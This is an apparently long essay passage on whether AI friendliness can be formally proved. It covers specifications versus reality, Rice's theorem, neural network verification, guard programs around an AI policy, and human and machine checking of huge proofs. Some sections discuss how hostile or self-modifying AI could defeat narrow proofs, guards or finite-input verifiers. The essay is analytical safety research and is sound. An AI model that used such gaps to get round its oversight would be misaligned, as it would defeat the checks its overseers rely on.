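Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that tests programs on randomly chosen inputs. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguished four levels: the property people want, the specification of what the system does, the implementation that does it, and reality.

In the block of flats, the property might be that no resident gets dangerously cold. The specification might require the controller to open a flat's heating valve whenever the sensor there reads below 60 degrees. The implementation is the controller's code, and reality includes a sensor above an oven and a valve that sticks. A proof can show that the code sends the right signal for every sensor reading. But a resident could still get dangerously cold, because the specification relies on a sensor that the oven warms or because the valve sticks.

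Dalrymple and colleagues use a world model to connect the system with reality. Hatfield-Dodds objected in a talk that they had "just moved it around a bit", since somebody now has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather people worked directly on threat modelling, which means listing what might go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't happen. Hatfield-Dodds supported formal verification as one of several methods and objected mainly to exaggerated claims for it.

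### The defenders' replies

Dalrymple and colleagues had already answered that any method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes them explicit. This is a good reply to someone who rejects models altogether, because threat modelling also depends on such assumptions. But making assumptions explicit doesn't make them true. Proof mainly guards against errors in long chains of reasoning, so it adds little when the conclusion depends on one doubtful assumption about how people behave.

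Their framework can also include uncertainty about the model, so that a less reliable model yields a weaker guarantee. Dickson did not object to rough estimates of failure rates, but pointed out that estimating that a DNA machine makes a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less interesting than guaranteeing that it never will.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a bolder reply. They argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if it can, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because the AI may store its knowledge in a form that nobody can audit, and it can correct a plan as it goes along. It also has to find only one harmful plan that works, whereas a proof of safety has to rule out all of them.

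Defenders also point to bridges. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to below 0.4% per decade. An AI could design a bridge and prove that the design follows all the engineers' rules. But those rules protect against mistakes by people who want the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could search for a design that follows every rule and still collapses. Defenders accept this and propose proofs that cover every attack open to a specified class of adversaries. The guarantee then depends on whether that class includes the actual adversary.

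Defenders say they wanted a biosafety board to approve a list of DNA sequences and a synthesiser that provably makes nothing else, not a machine that works out which sequences are safe for people. One commenter on Dickson's post therefore calls the argument about simulating human bodies a straw man. The 2024 framework supports both sides. It mentions synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, which is a modest aim, but it also describes an AI that assesses the risk of any given sequence, and Dickson's criticism applies to that.

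### What a narrow proof leaves out

The approved list shows what a narrower proof can do. For a synthesiser with a list L, the statement is:

for every order x: if the machine makes x, then x is on L

This statement doesn't mention harm, so it needs no theory of what is good for people. Proving it still requires a model of the synthesiser, including ways to tamper with it. The statement also doesn't depend on who places the order, so the proof would still hold however many times an AI rewrote itself, provided that no version could alter or bypass the synthesiser.

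There is good evidence that such proofs can be useful. In an earlier programme by the US defence research agency DARPA, software with formally verified components withstood determined attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. ARIA now hopes that AI will make this kind of protection affordable. Its claim covers only attacks made by sending data to a computer, and excludes tricking employees, tampering with suppliers and physical eavesdropping. ARIA estimates that the attacks it covers account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of that cost in place.

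The list of approved sequences may also be wrong. Dickson cites a paper on building an infectious horsepox virus from synthesised DNA fragments. A board that approved each fragment separately could miss what they make together. An AI could also use a different synthesiser or persuade someone to help. Additional narrow proofs would block more of these routes, but each covers only a danger somebody has thought of.

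It is also easier to show that a program is safe from attack than to show that it will never cause harm elsewhere. To show that an AI's own server resists attack, engineers need a model of that server and of everything that can reach it. To show that the AI never damages anybody else's server, they would need to model every other server, including its undiscovered bugs, because a sequence of ordinary requests might crash one. Friendliness requires a guarantee that the AI won't harm people or other computers.

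None of these narrow proofs distinguishes an AI with good goals from one with bad goals that has no chance to act on them. Both would satisfy the statement about the synthesiser. Defenders of the approach increasingly describe its aim as protecting infrastructure from hostile AI, which doesn't require the AI to be friendly. That is a sensible aim, but the protection wouldn't stop an AI that could build its own infrastructure elsewhere.

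The condition that a successor keeps its predecessor's goals, Goals(Aₙ₊₁) = Goals(Aₙ), can be stated without defining what is good. If the goals are written in a separate piece of code, a computer can check that the two versions are identical, but identical code can lead to different results. Suppose the thermostat's goal is to steer the sensor reading towards 73, and its successor has a sensor that measures in Celsius. The successor then heats the room towards 163 degrees Fahrenheit. A proof that the goal survives therefore needs a world model that connects the number 73 with the temperature of the room. For an AI based on a neural network, the builders would also have to find the goals, because nobody wrote them down as a separate piece of code.

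## Could the statement be proved of a real AI system?

Suppose people had agreed on an exact statement of friendliness. The most convenient way to apply it would be an algorithm that takes any program and correctly determines whether it is friendly. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 shows that no such algorithm exists.

### Why there is no general test

Rice's theorem covers properties that depend only on what a program does. "Sorts every list correctly" is such a property, but "has fewer than 100 lines" is not, because two programs that do the same thing can differ in length. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. The theorem is:

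No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of this kind.

The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. If we had a perfect test for friendliness, we could take any program M and input w and write a new program that first runs M on w, without any outside effect, and then behaves exactly like F, a friendly AI. If M stops, the new program is friendly. If M never stops, the new program never acts, so it benefits nobody and isn't friendly. The test could therefore decide whether M stops on w for every M and w, which Turing showed to be impossible. The same argument works for harmlessness, which a program can have by doing nothing, if we replace F with a harmful program.

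The standard reply is that builders don't have to test every program, because they can choose one designed to be provable. For example, the cooling unit that starts when a program finds a contradiction in set theory is very hard to verify, so a sensible engineer would install a different one. Builders can also use a verifier that accepts a program only if it comes with a proof. Such a verifier rejects some good programs, but it never has to decide the hard cases. Compilers for many programming languages already work this way. They reject any program that might try to add a number to a word, even if the faulty line would never run.

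This reply succeeds only if some programs are both provable and capable enough to be worth building. Rice's theorem leaves that open.

### A claim that general AI cannot be certified

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) argues for a stronger claim, that no AI can be both truly general and persistently certifiable as safe. The argument assumes that a general AI can compute anything a computer can and can change itself without restriction. A fixed rule Φ turns each program x into its successor Φ(x). The successor's behavior depends only on x's behavior, and Φ is "disruptive", meaning roughly that it turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

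The main theorem about self-modification is that no algorithm can decide, for every x, whether x and Φ(x) are either both safe or both unsafe. The theorem is correct and again follows from Rice's theorem, because whether a program keeps its safety status under Φ is a non-trivial property of what the program does.

Gumbau Mezquita concludes from it that a lasting certificate is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it does, and that such a system is no longer general. This doesn't follow. Suppose every version of a thermostat program reports a version number when asked. Φ writes a successor that reports the next number and controls the temperature in the same way. Φ can still be disruptive, for instance by leaving out the cooling in the successor of any program that reports −1. But if the first version reports 1 and is safe, a short proof by induction certifies every later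 version as safe, even though the program keeps changing what it does.

The paper's example of a disruptive rule also contradicts the conclusion. In that example, a program is safe if it gives an answer for every input, and Φ deletes every answer except the one for input 0. No general method can decide which programs are safe. But the successor of a safe program is always unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe can predict what Φ will do to it.

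The paper does answer one version of the standard reply, a 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to restrict AI to programs that are certain to halt on a finite machine, so that a verifier could in principle check everything they might do. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this for any single machine but points out that the check may take impossibly long. Chess, for example, is finite but has about 10^44 positions. There is also no general method for all finite machines at once, because Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the statements that are true in every finite structure. Both points are objections to a general method and don't affect a builder who wants one proof about one design.

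Another of the paper's theorems is that a program can always fool a verifier that observes it on a finite set of inputs, by behaving well on those inputs and badly on others. That is a good reason to distrust testing, but a proof about a program's code doesn't have this limitation. For example, the lemmas about a multiplier circuit cover all 2^128 pairs of inputs without trying any of them.

The paper nearly concedes the reply in its practical part, which lists "proof-carrying code" as one way to contain an AI. Under this method, an AI must attach a proof of safety before it acts. The drawback is that the AI can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex. Schmidhuber accepted the same limitation for the Gödel machine. How much it would restrict a capable AI is an engineering question that computability theory doesn't answer.

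### How far proofs about ordinary software have come

For decades, engineers have designed software to be provable, but this takes great effort. The proof of the seL4 kernel took about 20 person-years. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), the proof is 200,000 lines long for 8,700 lines of C, or 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

Language models have since taken over much of this work. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) gave models a formal specification and asked them to write both a program and a proof that the program meets it. One task is to add two numbers written as strings of 0s and 1s. The specification requires the output to be a valid string whose value is the sum, and the proof must cover strings of any length. For most tasks, the models had five attempts. They saw the checker's error messages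 after each failure.

The success rates were 82% in the language Dafny, 44% in Verus (a tool for verifying Rust programs), and 27% in the proof assistant Lean. In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver fills in many of the steps, whereas in Lean the model has to construct the proof itself. The rates also may not be directly comparable, because nearly two thirds of the Lean tasks come from a source with no counterpart in the other two languages.

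Bursuc and colleagues reported that success rates rose from 68% to 96% in a year on an older, easier test, in which the model is given the program and only has to restore missing hints for the solver. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the 96% combines the successes of several models and the best single model reached about 89%.

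Newer results suggest that the figures for Lean are out of date. CLEVER is a set of 161 Lean problems in which the model also has to write the specification from an English description. *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) noted that when CLEVER appeared, every method its makers tried struggled to complete the whole task. A year later, according to a summary by ScienceToStartup, the coding agent Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems and had a high success rate on the whole task. The benchmark's own stricter scoring accepted 81.3% of the specifications.

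The largest project so far concerns software that people use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes work with Theorem, a formal verification company. The AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds libraries huge numbers of random inputs to see whether they crash. Claude turned these tests into theorems. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, each theorem is that a test program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion, on every input under 64 MB. Testing could not establish this, because there are more than 10^150,000,000 such inputs.

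The proofs total about 180 million lines in the proof assistant Rocq. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) gives an average of about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the random tests had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. The theorems are about compiled code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They use a model of RISC-V, a relatively simple family of processors, and do not cover multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at run time, or faulty hardware. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) reports a proof for x86, the more complicated instruction set of most PCs and servers. It covers one Linux process from start to finish, and Leip believes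 it is the first published proof to do so.

The library proofs have 900 times as many lines as seL4's, but they establish much less about each program. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. Most of the library proofs show only that a program never crashes, which could be true even of an image library that turned every photograph into a black square. For a few programs Claude proved more, for instance that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib follows the published standard.

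That kind of proof needs a standard to compare the program with, and often none exists. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, point out that even the programming language Python has no precise written definition. In practice, "Python" means whatever its main implementation, CPython, does. They had AI agents copy CPython's functions line by line into Lean and prove theorems about the copies. So far, 4,071 functions have passed review, about 16% of the total, and the work has produced 418 bug reports. But the theorems are about the copies, and the evidence that each copy matches the real function comes from tests with tens of thousands of inputs.

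Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing the specification and choosing the model. Their company sells such services, but the evidence supports their conclusion. This is a problem for proving friendliness, because a specification of friendliness is far harder to write than one of Python.

### Why neural networks are different

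Engineers could use the same methods to verify all the software that runs a language model, from the operating system to the code that multiplies matrices. This would prove that the computer calculates exactly the output that the network's weights determine. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a large network has billions of them. The proof would not show that the network's goals are friendly, because it would also hold for a network trained to harm people.

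A useful theorem would have to be about the network's weights, where the usual method of proving something about each part fails. An engineer can split a multiplier into adders and prove a lemma about each one because someone built it out of adders. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the output, without producing a description of what each part does. If the network has something like a goal, it isn't contained in any single weight or line of code.

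A network that reads an input of limited length performs a finite calculation, so Rice's theorem isn't the difficulty here, and in principle one could try every input. But a model that reads 1,000 tokens (pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^4,699 possible inputs, which is too many to try.

Researchers have built verifiers that avoid trying every possible input. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues examined 45 small networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with 300 hidden units and five numerical inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft. They proved, for example, that a network never recommends "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. Each hidden unit passes on its input if that is positive and outputs 0 otherwise, so 300 units give 2^300 combinations of cases, or about 10^90. The verifier ruled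 out most of these in large groups. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so the worst cases probably take exponentially long.

Most later verifiers calculate bounds. They start with a range for each input and work out a range for every unit, layer by layer. For an image classifier the typical theorem is:

for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε: label(x′) = label(x)

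Bounds are quick to calculate but can be loose. Suppose x lies between 1 and 2, one unit outputs x, another outputs x − 1, and the next layer subtracts the second from the first. The result is always 1. A verifier that keeps only the ranges calculates that the first output lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so it can show only that the difference lies between 0 and 2. Better verifiers track how the units depend on one another, which takes more time and memory.

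By 2022 the annual competition for these tools included VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights, though only for very small changes to an image. The language model GPT-3 had more than a thousand times as many weights in 2020. A bigger problem than size is that the theorem establishes only that the label stays the same near one particular image, not that the label is right. For text, it isn't even clear which changes are small, since deleting the word "not" can reverse the meaning of an instruction. The collision-avoidance theorem was more useful because its inputs were distances and speeds, so engineers could describe a dangerous situation exactly.

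### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried to supply the missing plan in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) by working out how a network does its job. They trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to output the largest number in a short list. The main version had one layer and read four numbers from 0 to 63. They then proved lower bounds on its accuracy, the share of lists for which it gives the right answer.

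The longest proof consists of running the network on all 64^4 lists, about 16.8 million, and gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the mechanism that the researchers found, in which the network gives larger numbers more influence and copies the most influential number to its output. This proof can show that influence rises steeply enough with size, and that the copying works, without going through every list.

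But the weights follow this mechanism only approximately. Each table of weights is a simple pattern plus small irregularities, and a short proof has to assume that the irregularities do as much damage as possible. Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing the proof, on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs generally guaranteed a lower accuracy, although the network's actual accuracy was unchanged. A more faithful account of the mechanism led to a better guarantee. Gross and colleagues found that a key obstacle was the way irregularities accumulate from one step to the next. If the allowance for them merely doubled at each layer, it would grow about a thousandfold in ten layers, and the guarantee would soon be worthless.

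One specialist in formal methods now considers proving things about trained networks unworkable, mainly because of the computation required. Even for this toy problem, the computation grew almost as fast as the cube of the network's width, which is the number of values that represent each token. That growth rate alone doesn't seem to rule out proofs about larger models. GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, and the cube of that is about two trillion. A modern AI chip can do that many operations in seconds. The stronger objection is that the toy network has one layer and one task, which the researchers understood almost completely. Nobody understands a large language model nearly as well, and each extra layer loosens the bound.

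Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) later went a little further with networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, so the networks have only 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, whereas earlier explanations of these networks gave no useful guarantee. But a threefold speedup would make little difference for a system with 10^4,699 possible inputs. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center is trying "heuristic arguments", which treat unexplained irregularities as if they were random instead of assuming the worst. This may extend to larger networks, but it gives an estimate instead of a guarantee.

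### Proving something about a guard instead

Gross and Agrawal went on to found Theorem and are among the authors of the 123-library project. Their newer work uses AI to write proofs about ordinary programs, and this suggests another way to make an AI safer. Engineers can leave the network unexplained and put a small, provable program between it and the world. If G(π) is the system that results from placing a guard G around an AI with policy π, the statement becomes:

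for every π and every w in W: G(π) acts as the specification requires in w

The words "for every π" make this provable. In the block of flats, the guard might open a heating valve whenever the sensor reads below 60 degrees, and otherwise let the AI decide. The proof that the valve is open whenever the reading is below 60 takes a few lines, and it is the same whether the AI is a simple timer or a network with a trillion weights. Like the proof about the DNA synthesiser, it still holds after any rewrite of the AI that leaves the guard in place. Researchers call this arrangement shielding.

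People could learn something about an AI's goals from a proof about the top layer of its control, which is the kind of proof Muehlhauser had in mind. They can't learn about its goals from a proof about a guard, because a guard only vetoes or replaces actions.

The guard also has to recognise when the AI proposes a dangerous action. A temperature below 60 degrees is easy to recognise, but a guard for a language model would have to recognise misleading advice, which requires much of the knowledge that made the network too complicated to verify. Builders could use a second network as the guard, but then they would have to prove something about that network too.

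Gumbau Mezquita argues that supervision by other AIs can never produce a certificate, because each supervisor needs its own supervisor. The theorem assumes that every supervisor rewrites itself, so it doesn't apply to a fixed guard or proof checker. It is more relevant to a guard that keeps learning.

Proofs about the AI's output work best when the output is a program, as in the division of labour that Tegmark describes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, would also rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it. When a program adds two strings of 0s and 1s, the specification fully determines the result. Advice to a hospital about which ward to close has no such specification, because whether it does good or harm depends on what the staff and patients do next.

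## Why is it hard for people to check such a proof?

When a mathematician submits a proof to a journal, the editor asks one or more specialists to referee it. A written proof leaves out many steps that experts can fill in, and referees don't fill in all of them. They follow the main idea, work through the steps that look likely to contain errors, and check whether the result agrees with what they already know.

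Referees who already believe a result may read its proof less carefully. Zeilberger (2026) gives an example. Google DeepMind published an AI translation of one of Zeilberger's papers into the proof assistant Lean, and the translation exposed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma. The lemma was true and the repair was easy, but the referees had missed the error. Zeilberger thought they had probably read the passage too quickly because they believed the lemma.

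A long proof has more places where such an error could occur. If it consists of thousands of similar cases, readers have little reason to stay alert. If its methods are new, few people are qualified to read it. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry, is an example. Kornai (2012), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, described it as 20,000 pages long and written by about 100 people. He thought that at most a couple of hundred people could judge it, and that most of them had contributed to it.

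The formal proofs that 123 software libraries don't crash come to about 180 million lines. At one line a minute, someone working 2,000 hours a year would need about 1,500 years to read them. A proof about a powerful AI would probably be much longer.

### How often are published proofs wrong?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how many published proofs contain errors. The writer Gwern collected anecdotes in *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* and concluded that serious errors are common, but that a theorem with a flawed proof usually turns out to be true. Ralph Boas, who edited a journal that reviews new mathematics, reportedly said that most of the new results were true but that perhaps half of the proofs were wrong. German publishers hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct the mistakes in David Hilbert's collected papers, which took her three years. She repaired every paper without major changes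 to the theorems, except for a late attempt to prove the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets.

This pattern is not surprising, because mathematicians usually try to prove statements that examples and analogies already support. False theorems are also easier to catch, because a single counterexample refutes them even if nobody can find the error in the proof.

Gwern admits that the evidence is anecdotal. We have Boas's remark secondhand, from a colleague, and memorable errors are more likely to be collected than dull ones. The collection shows that even great mathematicians make errors, but not how often.

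Kornai tried to calculate a minimum error rate for papers in mathematics and physics from three known errors. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any flat map, was accepted for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a flaw in it. In 1947, Sin-Itiro Tomonaga's team found a mistake in a 1939 physics calculation by Sidney Dancoff, after first making the same mistake themselves. In 2007, physicists found an error in a calculation of the electron's magnetism, and the correction was more than 50 times the stated margin of uncertainty. Kornai assumed that scientists had published at most three million papers in the two fields, so three errors implied a rate of at least one in a million. This lower bound is valid but very weak, because it would also hold if half of all the papers were wrong.

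AI has made it easier to look for errors. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using it to check a few dozen published papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five of them, all of them real. That is probably about one paper in ten, roughly 100,000 times Kornai's minimum. But Castillo-Ramirez chose papers that interested him, including one that already seemed doubtful, and the AI may have missed other errors. He notes that mathematicians rarely correct such mistakes in print, so later readers may never hear of them.

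### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler proposed that no arrangement of equal spheres fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It had about 300 pages of text and relied on some 40,000 lines of computer code. The code listed the arrangements that could be denser and proved the inequalities needed to rule them out.

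The referees spent five years checking the proof. They found no error, but they were exhausted and could say only that they were "99% certain" it was correct. Adams (2016) explains in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* that this was very unusual, because journals normally expect referees to be sure. The journal agreed to publish the proof anyway.

Hales wanted to remove the remaining doubt, so in 2003 he started Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof. He divided the main text into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for each. Flyspeck finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years, with some 500,000 lines of proof. The formal proof of the main text alone took about 1.3 billion elementary steps. Computers also proved about 23,000 non-linear inequalities, which took 5,000 hours of processing. The project found small errors in the original proof, but none that affected the result.

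Adams argued that even this proof needed an independent audit. Anyone could download the files and run them again, but a successful run doesn't show that the half a million lines prove the right theorem. Suppose the definition of a packing required the centres of the spheres to be at least three radii apart. The computer could still prove the 74% limit, but the theorem would not cover a stack of oranges, because the centres of touching spheres are only two radii apart.

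An auditor would read the final statement and every definition it relies on, look for added axioms that might contradict one another, and confirm that the files produce the claimed theorem. The auditor would also consider known weaknesses in the proof assistant, including ways it might display a formula misleadingly. Adams wanted an outside expert to do this without assuming anything about the team's reputation.

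Flyspeck, the computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture, shows why auditors need to examine a proof's axioms. The final theorem in the main session states that the conjecture is true if the list of possible arrangements is complete and the non-linear inequalities hold. About 600 separate sessions proved the inequalities, and a routine checked their results before adding them to the main session as an axiom. A different proof assistant checked the list. An auditor has to examine how these parts fit together, because no single run of a proof assistant checked the whole argument.

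### Belief as a social process

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs about software would never earn the trust that mathematicians give to theorems. Mathematicians don't believe a theorem just because somebody has written down a proof. They discuss the proof with colleagues, teach it, simplify it and use the theorem in their own work, and in doing so they find many of the errors. Proofs about programs are long, tedious and specific to one program, so the three expected that nobody would want to read them, teach them or build on them.

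Edsger Dijkstra, a leading advocate of proving programs correct, dismissed an early version of the paper as "a political pamphlet from the middle ages". Formal methods researchers usually reply that a machine-checked proof doesn't need interested readers, because a computer checks the billionth step as reliably as the first. People do have to trust the checking program, but many proofs depend on the same checker, so its users have good reason to study it and report its faults. The social process then applies to the checker and its logic instead of to each proof.

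Flyspeck supports this reply, since a computer finished checking a proof that had exhausted its referees. But the reply covers only the steps of a proof. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis also doubted specifications, which for real software can be as long and messy as the program itself. Many mathematicians know what the Kepler conjecture should state, but a particular program's specification may have no readers except the people who wrote it.

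### How people checked the AI proofs of 2026

In 2026, AI systems produced important mathematics faster than people could read it, and some results were much harder to check than others.

The easiest result to check was a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found by the AI model Fable. The conjecture states that if a map uses polynomials to send points to other points, and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses it. For years, mathematicians considered the two-dimensional case a theorem because of faulty proofs. Fable's counterexample is in three dimensions, so the two-dimensional case is still unsettled. One can check the counterexample without knowing how the AI found it, by calculating the determinant and confirming that the map sends two different points to the same place. Terence Tao, in *A digestion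 of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), noted that it was extremely quick to verify.

The disproof of the unit distance conjecture took more work to check. Paul Erdős proposed in 1946 that among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. No single picture can refute this, because it concerns growth as *n* increases without limit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with an argument that people had to read, and nine outside mathematicians verified the argument.

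In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Such novelty makes a referee's experience less useful. Most of OpenAI's October papers were also hard to read even for experts, theHigherGeometer (2026) commented on the social network Mastodon. One reader asked Claude for a clearer version of the Unique Games proof.

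OpenAI also supplied a Lean version, but a Lean file helps only if it proves the theorem in the paper. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, examined the October release. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it.

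The Riemann hypothesis was the most demanding case. It concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and states that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, released without a paper because the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. The Kepler referees had covered about 60 pages a year, and at that rate checking the written version would have taken more than 4,000 years.

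*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked the Lean proof in about a day. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people ran Alpöge's files and obtained the same list of elementary proof steps. Two comparison programs confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, so the files had not changed the meaning of "zeta function". Lean's kernel and several independently written checkers then accepted the proof, working from the exported list of steps, which cannot run hidden code.

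Rubinstein (2026) ran a separate check at the University of Waterloo, reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and also found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The communities declared full confidence in the proof, but Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from start to finish.

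On the day of Alpöge's release, Vakil posted a human-written draft proof by Alessandro Masullo (Vakil, 2026, *Hurried Announcement*). Another mathematician, Brian Conrad, had been studying it closely for months, and it was "so far looking good". About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in the 940-page draft (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A day of machine checking settled more than months of expert reading in this case, though one example can't establish a general rule.

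People were slower to understand the proof. By 25 November a group at Anthropic had used Claude to rewrite the Lean proof in about 76,000 lines. A person reading one line a minute would need eight months to get through it. Rubinstein was also writing a guide for human readers, with help from several AI models. Its second draft had 265 pages and still relied on 13 hypotheses that it didn't prove outright.

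The argument in such a guide may also differ from the one the computer checked. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write this proof in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result, which confirmed the theorem but not the written proof.

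Bastounis and his co-authors found similar mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, whereas the closest Lean theorem needs five and therefore proves less. They say that the Lean proof doesn't verify the paper's arguments, but they don't claim that the paper is wrong. Similarly, an explanation of why an AI is safe could contain mistakes even if the formal proof is valid.

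### Reading the statement instead of the proof

Computers can now check the steps of an enormous proof, but people still have to decide whether the statement being proved means what they want. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, the collection that exposed Zeilberger's error, warns that people need to verify whether the Lean statements match the originals.

Even a short statement can be wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. Buzzard's post on Xena gives a two-line Lean version that is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anyone who knows both Lean and mathematics can spot the problem. According to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, the Riemann release stated its theorems in only about twenty lines, using concepts that mathematicians had studied for well over a century.

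Other statements are much longer. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which Kornai thought in 2012 was not yet in sight. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Many of these describe the sporadic groups, which are exceptional cases that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions carefully. He thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom had managed to prove it.

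When a theorem claims to list every group of some kind, a successful proof is good evidence that the groups on the list are defined correctly. If someone defines one of them incorrectly, the real group will probably be missing from the list, so the theorem will be false and the attempt to prove it should fail. Mistakes in a specification of friendliness often have the opposite effect. If the definition of harm leaves out slow poisoning, the statement that the AI does no harm becomes weaker and easier to prove, so a successful proof is no evidence that the definition is complete.

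There is also no community of experts who could check the definitions the way number theorists could check Mathlib's zeta function, by comparing it with known values and with theorems they had used for decades. Philosophers and lawyers have studied harm for much longer, but they don't agree on a definition, and few of them could recognise their own in thousands of lines of code. People could test a definition against cases on which everyone agrees, but it also has to be right in situations that nobody has considered, which a powerful AI may create.

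Kornai thought that a friendliness proof would have to be short enough for people to verify. He was willing to rely on the fundamental theorem of algebra, which many people can check, but not on the four-colour theorem, whose proof needs a computer. One reader of *Bounding the impact of AGI* called this requirement naive and unrealistic. The Riemann proof supports that objection for the steps of a proof, but Kornai's requirement is still reasonable for the statement being proved and its definitions, because no proof-checking program can determine whether they express what people want.

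Mathematicians can also correct mistakes long after making them. Kempe's error went unnoticed for 11 years, but no disaster followed, and other mathematicians eventually proved the theorem. OpenAI has retracted three of its October papers because of a sign error. If people release a powerful AI because of a faulty proof, they may not get the chance to withdraw the AI.

If the proof is flawed, people also can't count on its conclusion being true. Flawed proofs in mathematics usually have true conclusions, partly because mathematicians already had good reasons to believe the theorems. The builders of a new AI might have no comparable reason, apart from the proof, to think it friendly.

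Two teams can reduce the risk by writing the specification separately and having a computer try to prove that the two versions are equivalent. If only one team forgets that a number can be 0, the attempt will probably fail and reveal the mistake. But the proof may still succeed when both teams overlook the same danger, such as slow poisoning.

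## How reliable are computer proof checkers?

The Lean and Mathlib communities accepted Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis because several programs had checked every step. Nobody could explain the whole argument, so people can't be more confident in the proof than they are in those programs. Proof checkers had an excellent record until 2026, when people began using AI to search them for faults and found quite a few.

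### From search to kernel

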